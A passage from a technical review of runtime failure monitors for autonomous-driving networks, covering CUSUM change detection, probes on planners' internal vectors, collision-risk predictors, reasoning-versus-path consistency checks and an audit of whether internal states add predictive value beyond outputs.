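and raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold $b$. The score can be a novelty score or the output of a probe. The allowance $k$ lies between the average score in normal driving and the average after a failure has begun. In normal driving, the sum therefore tends to fall back to zero, and after a change it climbs.

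In this example, scores average about 0.2 before the failure begins at step 6 and about 0.6 afterward. $k$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.7.

| Step | Score | Score − k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8: alarm |
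| 10 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The isolated score of 0.7 at step 3 causes no alarm because the next two scores bring the sum back to zero. The scores after the failure never exceed 0.7, so any single-score threshold low enough to catch the failure would also give a false alarm at step 3.

At 20 frames a second, the alarm comes 0.15 seconds after the first faulty frame. If the car left its lane as quickly as under Sato and colleagues' attack, the alarm would come about 0.75 seconds before it did so. That is too short for a human driver to react but perhaps long enough for the car to brake or hold its course. Raising $b$ to 1.0 would prevent more false alarms but delay this alarm by one frame.

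The choice of $k$ has a firmer basis than a guess between two averages. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the classic form of the rule, in which each step adds the logarithm of a ratio. The ratio is the probability density of the new value after a change, $g$, divided by its density before, $f$. If both are normal distributions with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, then

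$$\ln\frac{g(x)}{f(x)} = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma^2}\left(x - \frac{\mu_0 + \mu_1}{2}\right).$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the score minus $k$, where $k$ is halfway between the two means. When both distributions are known and fixed, this rule gives the shortest worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms.

Internal states complicate the method because, in a network with memory, one disturbance affects many successive scores. If the score is the size of the disturbance, the flash of glare in the earlier example gives scores of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. With the settings above, the sum reaches 0.6 at the first frame and 1.1 at the second, and sets off the alarm. Without memory, the sum would have peaked at 0.6 and fallen back to zero. An engineer who sets the threshold as if successive scores were independent will get more false alarms than planned.

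### Forecasts that stay plausible while accuracy collapses

The most developed recent work on change detection in driving concerns trajectory predictors, networks that forecast where nearby vehicles will go. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, tested the kind of failure that output checks tend to miss. They shifted recorded vehicle paths by half a metre on average and at most one metre, and kept speeds and accelerations within the range of the training data. The vehicles still seemed to drive normally in their lanes, but the average forecast error rose from 1.17 to 2.89 metres.

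Their signal is the forecast error, which the car computes by comparing a forecast with what the other vehicle then does. This error is not an internal state, and the monitor needs no access to the network. However, the error of a three-second forecast can be fully measured only after three seconds, when a car at 30 metres per second has travelled 90 metres.

Forecast errors also vary widely in normal driving. Guo and Su (2025) give the example of a trip from a busy city centre to the airport, where errors are large among pedestrians and cyclists and small on the motorway. One fixed threshold would be too sensitive in the city or not sensitive enough on the motorway. Between 5.9 and 42.3 per cent of the errors belonged to the high-error mode, depending on the dataset and the predictor. Their first solution estimates the current mode from each new error and adjusts the threshold to it.

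The 2026 method takes account of how the modes follow one another. It looks at pairs of successive errors, because the errors 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and the errors 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 contain the same values but very different pairs. The monitor collects the errors in blocks of $m = 50$ and measures the distance $D_n$ between the pairs in block $n$ and the pairs typical of normal driving. This distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, is zero when the two distributions are the same and requires no assumption about their shape. The monitor then applies the CUSUM rule to the distances,

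$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + D_n - \zeta),$$

with $\zeta$ in the role of $k$.

Guo and Su adapt two guarantees from earlier theory. The mean time to a false alarm is at least $m e^{qb}$, where $q$ is a positive constant, so it grows exponentially with the threshold $b$. The worst-case average delay is at most

$$\frac{mb}{(\sqrt{d} - \sqrt{a})^2} + \frac{m\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{d} - \sqrt{a}},$$

which grows only in proportion to $b$. Here $d$ is the distance between the error pairs before and after the change, minus $\zeta$, and $a$ is a noise term that shrinks with longer blocks. If a threshold guarantees at least 55 blocks between false alarms, doubling it guarantees about 3,000, while the limit on the delay at most doubles.

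The guarantees hold only if the change causes a distance greater than $\zeta$, which nobody can check before a failure happens. In their experiments, Guo and Su set $\zeta$ to 0.05, the average distance in normal driving. An allowance equal to the average produces no drift in either direction, although they state that it makes the sum drift downwards, so a real monitor would need a somewhat higher value.

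They tested the method with two predictors on three public datasets: NGSIM from American highways, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, and ApolloScape from Beijing. The AUROC was 0.93, 0.89 and 0.84 respectively, compared with 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77 for their 2025 method. With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of the altered cases, the false-positive rate was still between 24 and 39 per cent.

The new method detected changes after 17.5 time steps, compared with 26.9 for the 2025 method, 41.4 for a classic CUSUM and 59.4 for a score computed from each error separately. When the errors included more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, the new method's delay rose to about 20.6 steps and the classic CUSUM's to as much as 62.9. When the type of change was unknown, a CUSUM designed to detect any shift above a minimum size took 16.4 steps, compared with 16.7 for the new method.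 Guo and Su point out that this CUSUM does so well only if the engineer picks the right minimum.

The ranking of the methods is more informative than their delays. Guo and Su compare the methods at a mean time to false alarm of "≈ 2" but give no unit. The unit cannot be time steps, because the method as described makes its first decision after 50 steps. For the same reason, a worst-case delay of 17.5 steps is hard to explain, unless the experiments used the overlapping blocks that Guo and Su mention in a note on computation. The altered paths are artificial, so the delays for real failures are unknown.

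The comparison also leaves out monitors that read internal features. Guo and Su considered them too different to compare fairly because they need access to the network and offer no guarantee on delays. It is therefore still unknown whether a score from inside the predictor would have risen earlier than the forecast error, though the score would have been available immediately.

### Identical behaviour, different interiors

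Sometimes a network's output cannot reveal how the network works, however often it is observed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Same behavior, different mechanism* with two tiny networks of noisy on-off units. One network has feedback between its units, while the other passes the signal along a simple chain. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give exactly the same output probabilities.

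Recording from a single interior unit is enough to identify the correct network. With a sensor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, reaching odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network takes about 17 trials when reading one unit and about four when reading all four. He and colleagues also prove that for every recurrent network and any one chosen delay, there is a network without feedback that produces the same outputs at that delay, though its outputs may differ at other delays.

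An internal difference matters for road safety only if it eventually affects the driving, as it did in the toy network's masked failure. The proof shows that a recording can reveal information that behaviour cannot, but not that this information predicts a crash.

Incomplete recordings also limit what a monitor can infer. He et al. left one of a network's four units unrecorded and measured integrated information, which is how strongly the network's parts act together. The same recordings were consistent with any value from 0 to 1.13 bits, where the maximum for such a network is 1.21 bits. In a network with two unrecorded units, setting one of them directly distinguished cases that had looked identical when the other units were only observed. A monitor in a moving car can hardly experiment on the driving network like this, but an engineer can do so in a simulator.

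They also trained 30 gated recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached perfect accuracy, but ten needed two units to carry the answer, 19 needed three and one needed four. In ten of the 30 networks, the number of units needed changed during training while the accuracy stayed the same. A monitor tuned to a few particular units could therefore stop working after an update that leaves the driving unchanged.

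### What a test on openpilot would need

Nobody appears to have published a test of a failure monitor on openpilot's recurrent state, or on the window of features that replaced it. In the closest studies, Sato and colleagues attacked the lane detection from outside, and Chen and colleagues rebuilt the network. The networks are public, so the main obstacle is the lack of labelled failures.

comma.ai has some simulated cases that would suit a closed-loop test. For *openpilot 0.10*, it ran 25 CARLA scenarios in which the car approaches a stopped vehicle at various speeds, the same situation as in the crashes that NHTSA is investigating. The default driving mode still relies on a separate rule for following the vehicle ahead. In training the network to detect that vehicle, comma.ai had been leaving out 78 per cent of low-speed frames, and the release cut this to 52 per cent. A researcher could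 check whether the vision features change before the network reports the stopped vehicle, and whether they do so when it never reports one.

Driver takeovers in real drives can serve as another kind of label, because openpilot logs every one. comma.ai has already used these logs to train a network on images from the driver-facing camera. The network predicts whether the driver will intervene in the next few seconds, as a sign of attention. It detected distraction well, but it also flagged relaxed drivers who were watching the road with their heads tilted. Such drivers rarely have a reason to intervene on open highways, so the network had learned to associate their posture with inattention. comma.ai had to label some images by hand to correct this.

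A probe trained on takeovers would have a similar problem, since people also take over to leave the motorway or because they dislike a safe manoeuvre. In 2021, Hotz considered using takeovers to learn which driving to penalise, but wrote that whatever a network learned from them would need frequent updates as the driving network changed. Releases 0.10, 0.10.3 and 0.11 each brought a new driving model, and a probe trained on the features of one model would need retraining and new tests before anyone could rely on it for the next.

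## Predicting collisions from the internals of end-to-end planners

A simulator can supply the labelled failures that a test on openpilot lacks, because a simulated car can crash as often as the experiment requires. Researchers have used simulated crashes to train probes on planners that keep separate internal vectors for road users, the map and the car itself. These probes rank dangerous moments well above ordinary ones, but they would raise frequent false alarms at the thresholds tested so far.

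*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022), an earlier monitor, needed no labelled failures. It measured how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering of a simple lane-keeping network. In normal driving, the most influential pixels lay along the lane, but shortly before a failure many lay in the background. The monitor reduced each map of pixel influence to a score and raised an alarm when the score passed a threshold set from normal driving. It predicted up to 98 per cent of 349 simulated failures, up to three seconds ahead, but even in the best settings only about 44 per cent of its alarms were correct.

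### Planners with separate vectors for road users, car and map

An end-to-end planner is a single network that turns camera images into a path, with all its stages trained together. Many later planners follow the design of UniAD, from 2023. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes UniAD as a turning point because its developers trained detection, mapping and prediction to serve the final plan rather than as separate goals.

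*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that UniAD's stages pass lists of vectors, usually called queries or tokens, to one another. One vector may represent a cyclist and another a lane. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports that UniAD's output heads produce three things in every cycle: a list of tracked road users with six-second forecasts, a map of the drivable area, and a path of six points half a second apart.

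VAD does much the same with a more compact description of the scene. DriveTransformer passes vectors for road users, the map and the plan through the same layers in parallel. These vectors interact through attention, which updates each one with a weighted mix of the others (*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Attention also updates them with information from the camera images and from earlier moments.

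Liang and colleagues sort the vectors of all three planners into actor, ego and map vectors. The ego vectors represent the car's own motion and intended manoeuvre. *Divide and Merge* (2025) defines the ego query as the features that a planner uses directly for motion planning, so the ego vectors are the closest to the planner's output.

### One risk direction per source

Liang and colleagues call their monitor the Structured Representation Probe. It first rescales each vector using the averages and spreads from training. It then gives each vector $x_n$ a risk value

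$$\ell_n = w_s \cdot x_n + b_s,$$

where $s$ is the vector's source. The risk direction $w_s$ holds one learned weight for each number in the vector, and $b_s$ is a learned offset. All road users share one direction, but the ego and map vectors have their own, because a number that signals danger in a description of a lorry may mean nothing in a description of a lane.

The probe then has to combine many risk values into one. A plain average would bury a single dangerous car among harmless ones, and a plain sum would grow with the number of vectors. Liang and colleagues use log-mean-exp pooling,

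$$g = \tau \ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n/\tau}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}},$$

where $N$ is the number of vectors from all sources together and $r$ is the final score between 0 and 1. A small $\tau$ brings $g$ close to the largest risk value, and a large $\tau$ brings it close to the average.

An example with three invented two-dimensional vectors shows the effect. Here $\tau$ is 1, as in most of the experiments.

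| Source | Vector | Risk direction | Offset | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road user | (1.5, 1) | (2, 1) | −1 | 3 |
| Own car | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| Map | (−1, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −2 |

The exponentials of the risk values are about 20.09, 0.14 and 0.14. Their mean is 6.79, the logarithm of the mean is 1.91, and the final score is 0.87. Averaging the risk values would have given 0.42, and taking the largest would have given 0.95.

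Crowded scenes still dilute the score. If 27 more vectors with a risk value of −2 join the three, the same dangerous road user produces a score of 0.44. The score falls because harmless vectors make up a larger share of the scene, so duplicating every vector would leave it unchanged. The choice of pooling made a modest difference in the experiments. On DriveTransformer, the mean lead time was 0.70 seconds with log-mean-exp pooling and 0.66 seconds with plain averaging.

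Training frames from the two seconds before a failure are labeled positive. Because these frames are rare, errors on them are weighted more heavily. The probe also learns to predict whether the coming failure is a collision with a moving road user, a collision with a fixed object or a rule violation. The alarm does not use these predictions, but learning them improves the risk directions. Training without these predictions reduced the AUROC on DriveTransformer from 0.833 to 0.793.

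The probe raises an alarm whenever $r$ reaches a threshold, which the engineer sets using validation routes held back from training. The probe has between 800 and 2,300 learned parameters. The largest version of DriveTransformer has 646 million, according to *DriveMamba* (2026).

### What the probe caught on simulated routes

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, covering various towns and weather conditions. Liang and colleagues used 132 routes to train the probes, 44 to validate them and 44 to test them. Each planner drove the routes, so each probe learned from the failures of its own planner.

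They compared the probe with three monitors that use the planner's visible outputs. Temporal consistency, which had the best AUROC of the three, measures how much the planned path and the controls have changed in recent frames. In the table, event recall is the share of failures with at least one alarm in the preceding two seconds, counting only the first failure on each route. Lead time is an average that counts misses as zero. Both measures use a threshold that allows alarms in at most 5 per cent of normal frames.

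| Planner | Monitor | AUROC | Event recall | Lead time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 0.833 | 0.497 | 0.70 |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 0.505 | 0.63 |
| UniAD | Probe | 0.868 | 0.725 | 1.12 |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 0.573 | 0.77 |
| VAD | Probe | 0.853 | 0.713 | 1.23 |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 0.723 | 1.16 |

The probe ranked frames better on all three planners, but it caught clearly more failures only on UniAD. On DriveTransformer, it missed half of the failures. The AUROC also fell as the horizon grew. On DriveTransformer, it dropped from 0.856 for failures within one second to 0.803 for failures within three.

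The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled failures, while its rivals compute their scores by fixed rules. Liang and colleagues did not train a similar probe on the planned path and the controls, so part of the gap may come from the labels rather than the internal state. Retraining the DriveTransformer probe without the ego vectors cut event recall from 0.497 to 0.310, whereas leaving out the road users raised it slightly, to 0.506. The plan comes from the ego vectors, so it may contain much of the same predictive information, and Advani and colleagues found in their audit that outputs can predict failures as well as internal states do.

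Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds behind these event recalls and lead times on the test routes, which isn't possible for a car that has yet to enter traffic. This choice doesn't affect the AUROC. In a fairer test, they applied the thresholds from the original validation routes, unchanged, to 220 new Bench2Drive routes and 20 routes from another benchmark, CARLA Leaderboard 2.0.

| Routes | Planner | False-positive rate | Event recall | Lead time (s) |
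|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Bench2Drive | DriveTransformer | 6.36% | 0.723 | 1.16 |
| New Bench2Drive | UniAD | 5.53% | 0.719 | 1.18 |
| New Bench2Drive | VAD | 2.66% | 0.690 | 1.07 |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | DriveTransformer | 2.88% | 0.684 | 1.08 |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | UniAD | 5.56% | 0.500 | 0.73 |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | VAD | 2.78% | 0.647 | 1.16 |

The probes therefore still worked on roads they were not trained on, in the same simulator. The Leaderboard recall figures are based on very few failures. They match 13 of 19, 9 of 18 and 11 of 17, so detecting one more failure would raise recall by more than five percentage points.

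A threshold fixed in advance can miss its target false-positive rate elsewhere too. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) monitored Apollo, Baidu's driving system, by reading the messages its modules exchange. They set thresholds on validation data to give a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, but the actual rate in the highway test, calculated from their precision and recall, was about 7 per cent. With a target of 1 per cent, it was nearly 2 per cent.

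In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter method on robot arms. They accepted a threshold only if separate calibration data supported limits on both false alarms and late or missed detections. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run with an accepted threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86 per cent of such runs, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for earlier methods.

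### Predicting the planner's own collision penalty

Another monitor, RiskMonitor, takes its labels from the collision loss, a penalty a planner receives during training when its planned path comes too close to where another road user actually went. The car cannot compute this penalty while driving because it doesn't know where other road users will go. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict whether the penalty would be positive, and left the planner unchanged.

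RiskMonitor uses the vector from which the planner decodes its path and the vectors from which it decodes the movements of other road users. Attention lets the road users that matter to the plan influence the planning vector most. One version, RiskMonitor-T, uses only these vectors. The other, RiskMonitor-G, also uses the decoded results, mainly the distance between the planned path and each road user's predicted path at six moments over the next three seconds. RiskMonitor-G scores each road user separately and adds the highest score to its collision estimate, since hitting any one of them counts as a collision.

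The main test used nuScenes recordings, with 700 scenes for training and 150 for testing. It was open-loop, so no car followed the plans. A plan counted as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user's true position, which happened in 7 to 8 per cent of samples. Xiong and colleagues also tested a simple rule that applies the same one-metre check to the planner's own forecasts. In the table, average precision summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds, and random guessing would score about 0.08.

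| Planner | Measure | Rule on outputs | RiskMonitor-T | RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | AUROC | 0.786 | 0.824 | 0.903 |
| UniAD | Average precision | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.618 |
| VAD | AUROC | 0.716 | 0.851 | 0.907 |
| VAD | Average precision | 0.379 | 0.402 | 0.510 |
| GenAD | AUROC | 0.769 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| GenAD | Average precision | 0.442 | 0.461 | 0.560 |
| SparseDrive | AUROC | 0.778 | 0.876 | 0.908 |
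| SparseDrive | Average precision | 0.475 | 0.460 | 0.546 |

Internal vectors alone did not beat the simple rule in average precision on any planner, with differences within the margin of error. The rule and the vectors seem to catch different cases. A collision usually follows when the planner predicts an overlap with its own path, but it predicts one for only 45 to 61 per cent of collisions. The rule gives all samples without a predicted overlap a score of zero, whereas RiskMonitor-T can still rank them by risk.

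RiskMonitor-G did best, but the experiments don't show how much of its success depends on access to the planner's internal vectors. Every version that Xiong and colleagues built uses these vectors. They didn't test a monitor trained on only the predicted distances, which might have done nearly as well.

Collisions with objects that the planner failed to detect provide better evidence that the internal vectors are useful, because the planner's outputs contain no object to check. These collisions made up 11 to 21 per cent of the total. RiskMonitor-T separated them from safe samples with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.89, about as well as it separated other collisions. But at a threshold with a 10 per cent false-positive rate, it flagged a smaller share of them than of other collisions, and on UniAD it flagged few.

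Xiong and colleagues also connected the monitors to UniAD's brakes in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that recreates camera images from real drives and stages near-certain accidents. The collision rate fell from 63.9 per cent to 33.3 per cent with the rule, 26.5 per cent with RiskMonitor-T and 23.7 per cent with RiskMonitor-G. The rule barely helped when another vehicle approached head-on. Collisions occurred in 81.6 per cent of those runs with the rule, compared with 43.6 per cent with RiskMonitor-T. Every scenario is dangerous, so the test doesn't penalise needless braking. RiskMonitor-T may have done well on head-on approaches partly because its threshold made it quicker to brake.

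### From flagged frames to alarms an hour

At 20 frames a second, a monitor with a 5 per cent false-positive rate flags 3,600 frames in an uneventful hour, or one a second on average. At the false-positive rates measured with fixed thresholds on the new Bench2Drive routes, it would flag about 1,900 frames an hour for VAD and 4,600 for DriveTransformer.

The simulator runs at 20 frames a second, but the planners are slower. The probe took 6.47 milliseconds on DriveTransformer, 2.67 per cent of the planner's own running time, so the planner needed about 240 milliseconds per step on a data-centre graphics processor. A car that planned at that pace would produce about 15,000 plans an hour, and a 5 per cent rate would flag about 740 of them. The probe added 0.20 per cent to the running time on UniAD and 1.58 per cent on VAD, so the added computation is no serious obstacle to monitoring.

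A driver would experience fewer alarms than flagged frames, because a harmless situation that sets off the monitor usually does so for many frames in a row. Two frames 50 milliseconds apart show almost the same scene, and the internal vectors change little between them. The 3,600 frames would produce 180 alarms an hour if they came in one-second bursts, or 36 if they came in five-second bursts. Liang and colleagues do not count bursts, so the actual number for their probe is unknown.

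Clustering also makes event recall at a fixed false-positive rate hard to interpret. Consider a monitor that ignores the road and flags each frame at random with a probability of 5 per cent. The chance that it flags at least one of the 40 frames before a failure is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87.$$

This useless monitor would have an average lead time of about 1.17 seconds. By both measures, it would beat the probe on DriveTransformer and UniAD in the main test, but it would do so by giving thousands of separate alarms an hour, and its AUROC would be only 0.5. A similar problem occurred in Cheng, Briand and Xie's *EvoEye* tests, where a standard safe-distance rule was credited with detecting three of 25 highway collisions although every frame it flagged was safe. Monitors should therefore be compared at the same number of separate alarms, or after discarding isolated flags. When Cheng, Briand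 and Xie required three flagged frames in a row, their own monitor still caught all 25 highway collisions at the 5 per cent target.

Xiong and colleagues did count separate alarms. They treated consecutive flagged frames as one alarm, and called it false if no collision sample occurred during it or in the three seconds afterwards. RiskMonitor-G caught 34 to 54 per cent of the collision episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84 per cent with one every 30 seconds, depending on the planner. They set these thresholds on the test scenes too, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

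By the one-metre standard, the planners produced a new colliding plan every 26 to 45 seconds, so dangerous plans were far more common in this test than crashes are on the road. The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what the car does after an alarm, but it might be one an hour or less. The test scenes contain only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure such a rate. Failures were also much more common on the simulated routes than on real roads. A rival monitor that did no better than guessing on DriveTransformer had an average precision of 0.08, which suggests that about 8 per cent of frames preceded a failure. At that share, about a third of the frames the probe flagged would have preceded a failure. On real roads, almost all of its alarms would be false.

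### Checking written reasoning against the planned path

Some recent driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia with 10 billion parameters, might write that it will nudge left because a bin blocks part of the lane, and then plan its path for the next 6.4 seconds. A monitor can compare this text with the path without access to the model's activations, because both are outputs.

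In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 pairs, each with a reasoning text and a path, from simulated scenes based on real drives. People first judged the reasoning alone and found a third of the texts unreliable, mostly because they described something that was not there, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Only 16 of the 42 texts about lane changes were reliable. In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable reasoning, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre.

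The monitor had to find those 26 pairs. It gives the text and a numerical description of the path to a judge, usually a large language model, which rates their agreement from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. Raw positions can mislead the judge on a bend. In one case, the text described a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved right, and the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of its lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

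The improved monitor therefore looks up the possible routes on a detailed map and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared sideways distances from the path. It then gives the judge the car's distance from the lane centre at each point. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this raised the number of mismatches caught from 18 to 21 and cut false alarms from 15 to 4.

Paths that did not match their text were unsafe more often than those that did (7 of 26, compared with 2 of 74). The improved monitor flagged all 7 unsafe paths that did not match their text, but neither of the 2 that did. It also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths. The sample is small, and one person labelled most of it. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the monitor flagged between 7 and 10, depending on the judge.

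Speed is also a problem because the model makes a new plan every tenth of a second. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, a typical check took 3.75 seconds. Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, took about 0.1 seconds and caught 23 mismatches, but also raised 22 false alarms. Raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row can remove many false alarms. With a small Qwen model as the judge, this increased the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 per cent, but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 per cent.

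The larger uncertainty is whether the text is related to how the model chose the path. A language model can produce a plausible justification for a decision that it reached in another way. Yu and colleagues cite an evaluation of Alpamayo models in which further training often improved the paths while the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They also cite VLADriveBench, an experiment that altered the reasoning to see whether the driving changed. It did in Alpamayo 1.5, but the text had no causal influence on the path in ORION, another driving model.

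The monitor can still be useful even if the text is only a justification, because a path that contradicts the text is suspect. But agreement between the text and the path is then weak evidence of safety. A model that overlooks a pedestrian may write that the road is clear and plan to drive on, and the monitor would detect no contradiction.

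## An audit that asks whether internal access adds anything

The experiments with Liang's probe and RiskMonitor found warning signs in planners' internal vectors. Neither included a monitor trained on the outputs alone, so they could not measure how much the internal vectors added. Advani and colleagues made that comparison for the lane mapper LaneSegNet and the planner VAD. They could predict failures well from internal states, but in most of their tests their predictions were better without those states.

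### Three questions and one protocol

The audit tests whether a network makes larger errors when its internal state is unlike those in training, and whether a probe can learn to predict the errors from the internal state. It also tests whether the internal state improves a monitor that already has the network's outputs and, for the planner, the car's own motion.

Comparing how many failures two separate monitors catch cannot show whether internal access adds anything. Suppose a monitor that reads outputs catches 70 of 100 failures, and one that reads internal states catches 60. If those 60 are all among the 70, internal access adds nothing. If only 30 of them are, the two monitors together catch all 100.

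Advani and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of small network twice, once on the outputs and motion and once on the same inputs plus the internal state. They then scored both on the same frames. *Conditional probing* (2021) had already given this test a formal definition. Let $B$ be the baseline inputs, $h$ the internal state and $Y$ the label, and let $H_V$ be the smallest prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, that any monitor in a chosen family $V$ can reach. The information that $h$ adds is then

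$$I_V(h \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, h).$$

The result depends on $V$. If small networks gain nothing from $h$, a larger or better trained one still might.

### The lane map

For LaneSegNet, a frame counts as a failure if the predicted lanes are on average more than half a metre from the true ones. Advani and colleagues pair each predicted lane near the car with at most one true lane, then average the distances between the paired lanes' centre lines and between their edges, as seen from above. The average error over 4,439 validation frames was 0.50 metres, so failures include any map with above-average error, not only rare and severe cases.

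Novelty tracked this error moderately well. The best novelty score, computed from the network's view of the scene from above, reached an AUROC of 0.729. A probe trained on that view and the camera features reached 0.780.

The monitor that reads only outputs computes 167 numbers from the predicted lanes, including their confidence, length and curvature, how steady their widths are, and whether two of them nearly coincide. A lane that widens from three metres to six, or that the network predicts twice, is probably wrong whatever the real road looks like. This monitor reached an AUROC of 0.825, which fell to 0.811 when Advani and colleagues added the internal features.

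### What "no resolved improvement" means

The drop from 0.825 to 0.811 could be due to chance in which roads the validation set included. Advani and colleagues tested this with a bootstrap. They drew 2,000 random samples of recordings from the validation set, in which a recording could appear several times or not at all, and recalculated the difference between the two monitors for each sample. They drew whole recordings rather than individual frames because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, and treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

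The middle 95 per cent of the differences ran from −0.035 to +0.008. This interval includes zero, so the data do not settle whether the internal features helped or hurt, which is what Advani and colleagues mean by no statistically resolved improvement. The interval limits how much the features are likely to have helped, but it does not prove that they are worthless.

The result also depends on the random starting point of training. Averaged over five training runs, the difference became a gain of 0.006 (interval −0.016 to +0.027), so a modest benefit is still possible. Training the two monitors separately and then combining their scores gave a gain of 0.007 (interval −0.002 to +0.015).

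Gains this small would hardly matter in use. If the car rejected the 20 per cent of frames with the highest risk scores, failures would make up 32.86 per cent of the remaining frames with the output monitor and 32.78 per cent with the combined scores, a difference of about three frames in 3,550.

### The planner

For VAD, the baseline monitor uses the 24 numbers described earlier, which cover the planned path, the car's motion and the driving command. The combined monitor adds the 512-number planning state. Advani and colleagues tested both on recorded nuScenes drives, using several definitions of failure. The table gives the AUROC.

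| Failure of the planned path | Internal state | Path, motion and command | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human driver's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to one side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading more than 10° off in the last second | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Less than 1 m from a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not given |
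| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding the internal state brought no resolved improvement for any of these failures. The only higher score, for heading, is well within the uncertainty.

The result depended on the choice of baseline. For the second failure in the table, a monitor using only motion and command scored 0.753, and one using path and command scored 0.815. The internal state would have looked valuable compared with either of these. Only a monitor with both the path and the motion outperformed it.

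Novelty scores did no better than guessing on VAD, with AUROCs of 0.500 for camera features and 0.526 for bird's-eye-view features. But Advani and colleagues averaged these features over the whole image or scene, which discards where things are. A novelty score that kept the locations might have done better.

### Why speed reveals so much on nuScenes

A human drove the car in every nuScenes recording, and VAD proposes paths but never controls the car. The speed that the monitor reads is therefore the human driver's, and the first failure in the table is a departure of VAD's proposed path from the path the human drove.

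Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and VAD plans to continue at 8.8. If the driver keeps a steady speed, the six planned points fall behind the real car by 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6 metres. The average is 2.1 metres, which counts as a failure. A monitor can calculate this from the speed and the planned path, without any information about the road. Most of VAD's errors seem to have been of this kind. After three seconds, 79.2 per cent of the plans were more than a metre too far ahead or behind, but only 31.5 per cent were more than a metre to one side.

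Guessing that the driver will carry on as before is usually accurate. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that 73.9 per cent of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. They trained a planner without camera images, using only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and command. Its average path error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for a version of VAD that feeds the car's motion directly into its planner. When they gave that version of VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its path error rose only to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reported to it raised the error to 3.19 metres.

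Another version of VAD, which had an average error of 0.72 metres, takes in the car's motion only at an earlier stage, when the network builds its bird's-eye view. The audit probably used a version like this, because the planning state in the audit combines information about road users and the map but has no separate entry for motion. If so, some of the failures that the baseline monitor caught may be mistakes that VAD would have avoided with a direct speed reading.

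Motion does reach the planning state indirectly. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blame the early mixing of motion and camera features for planners that rely on the vehicle's current motion instead of what the cameras show. They built a planner with one branch that works without motion and another that relies on it. Internal states from the first branch would overlap less with the information a baseline monitor already has, so that planner would be useful for a second audit.

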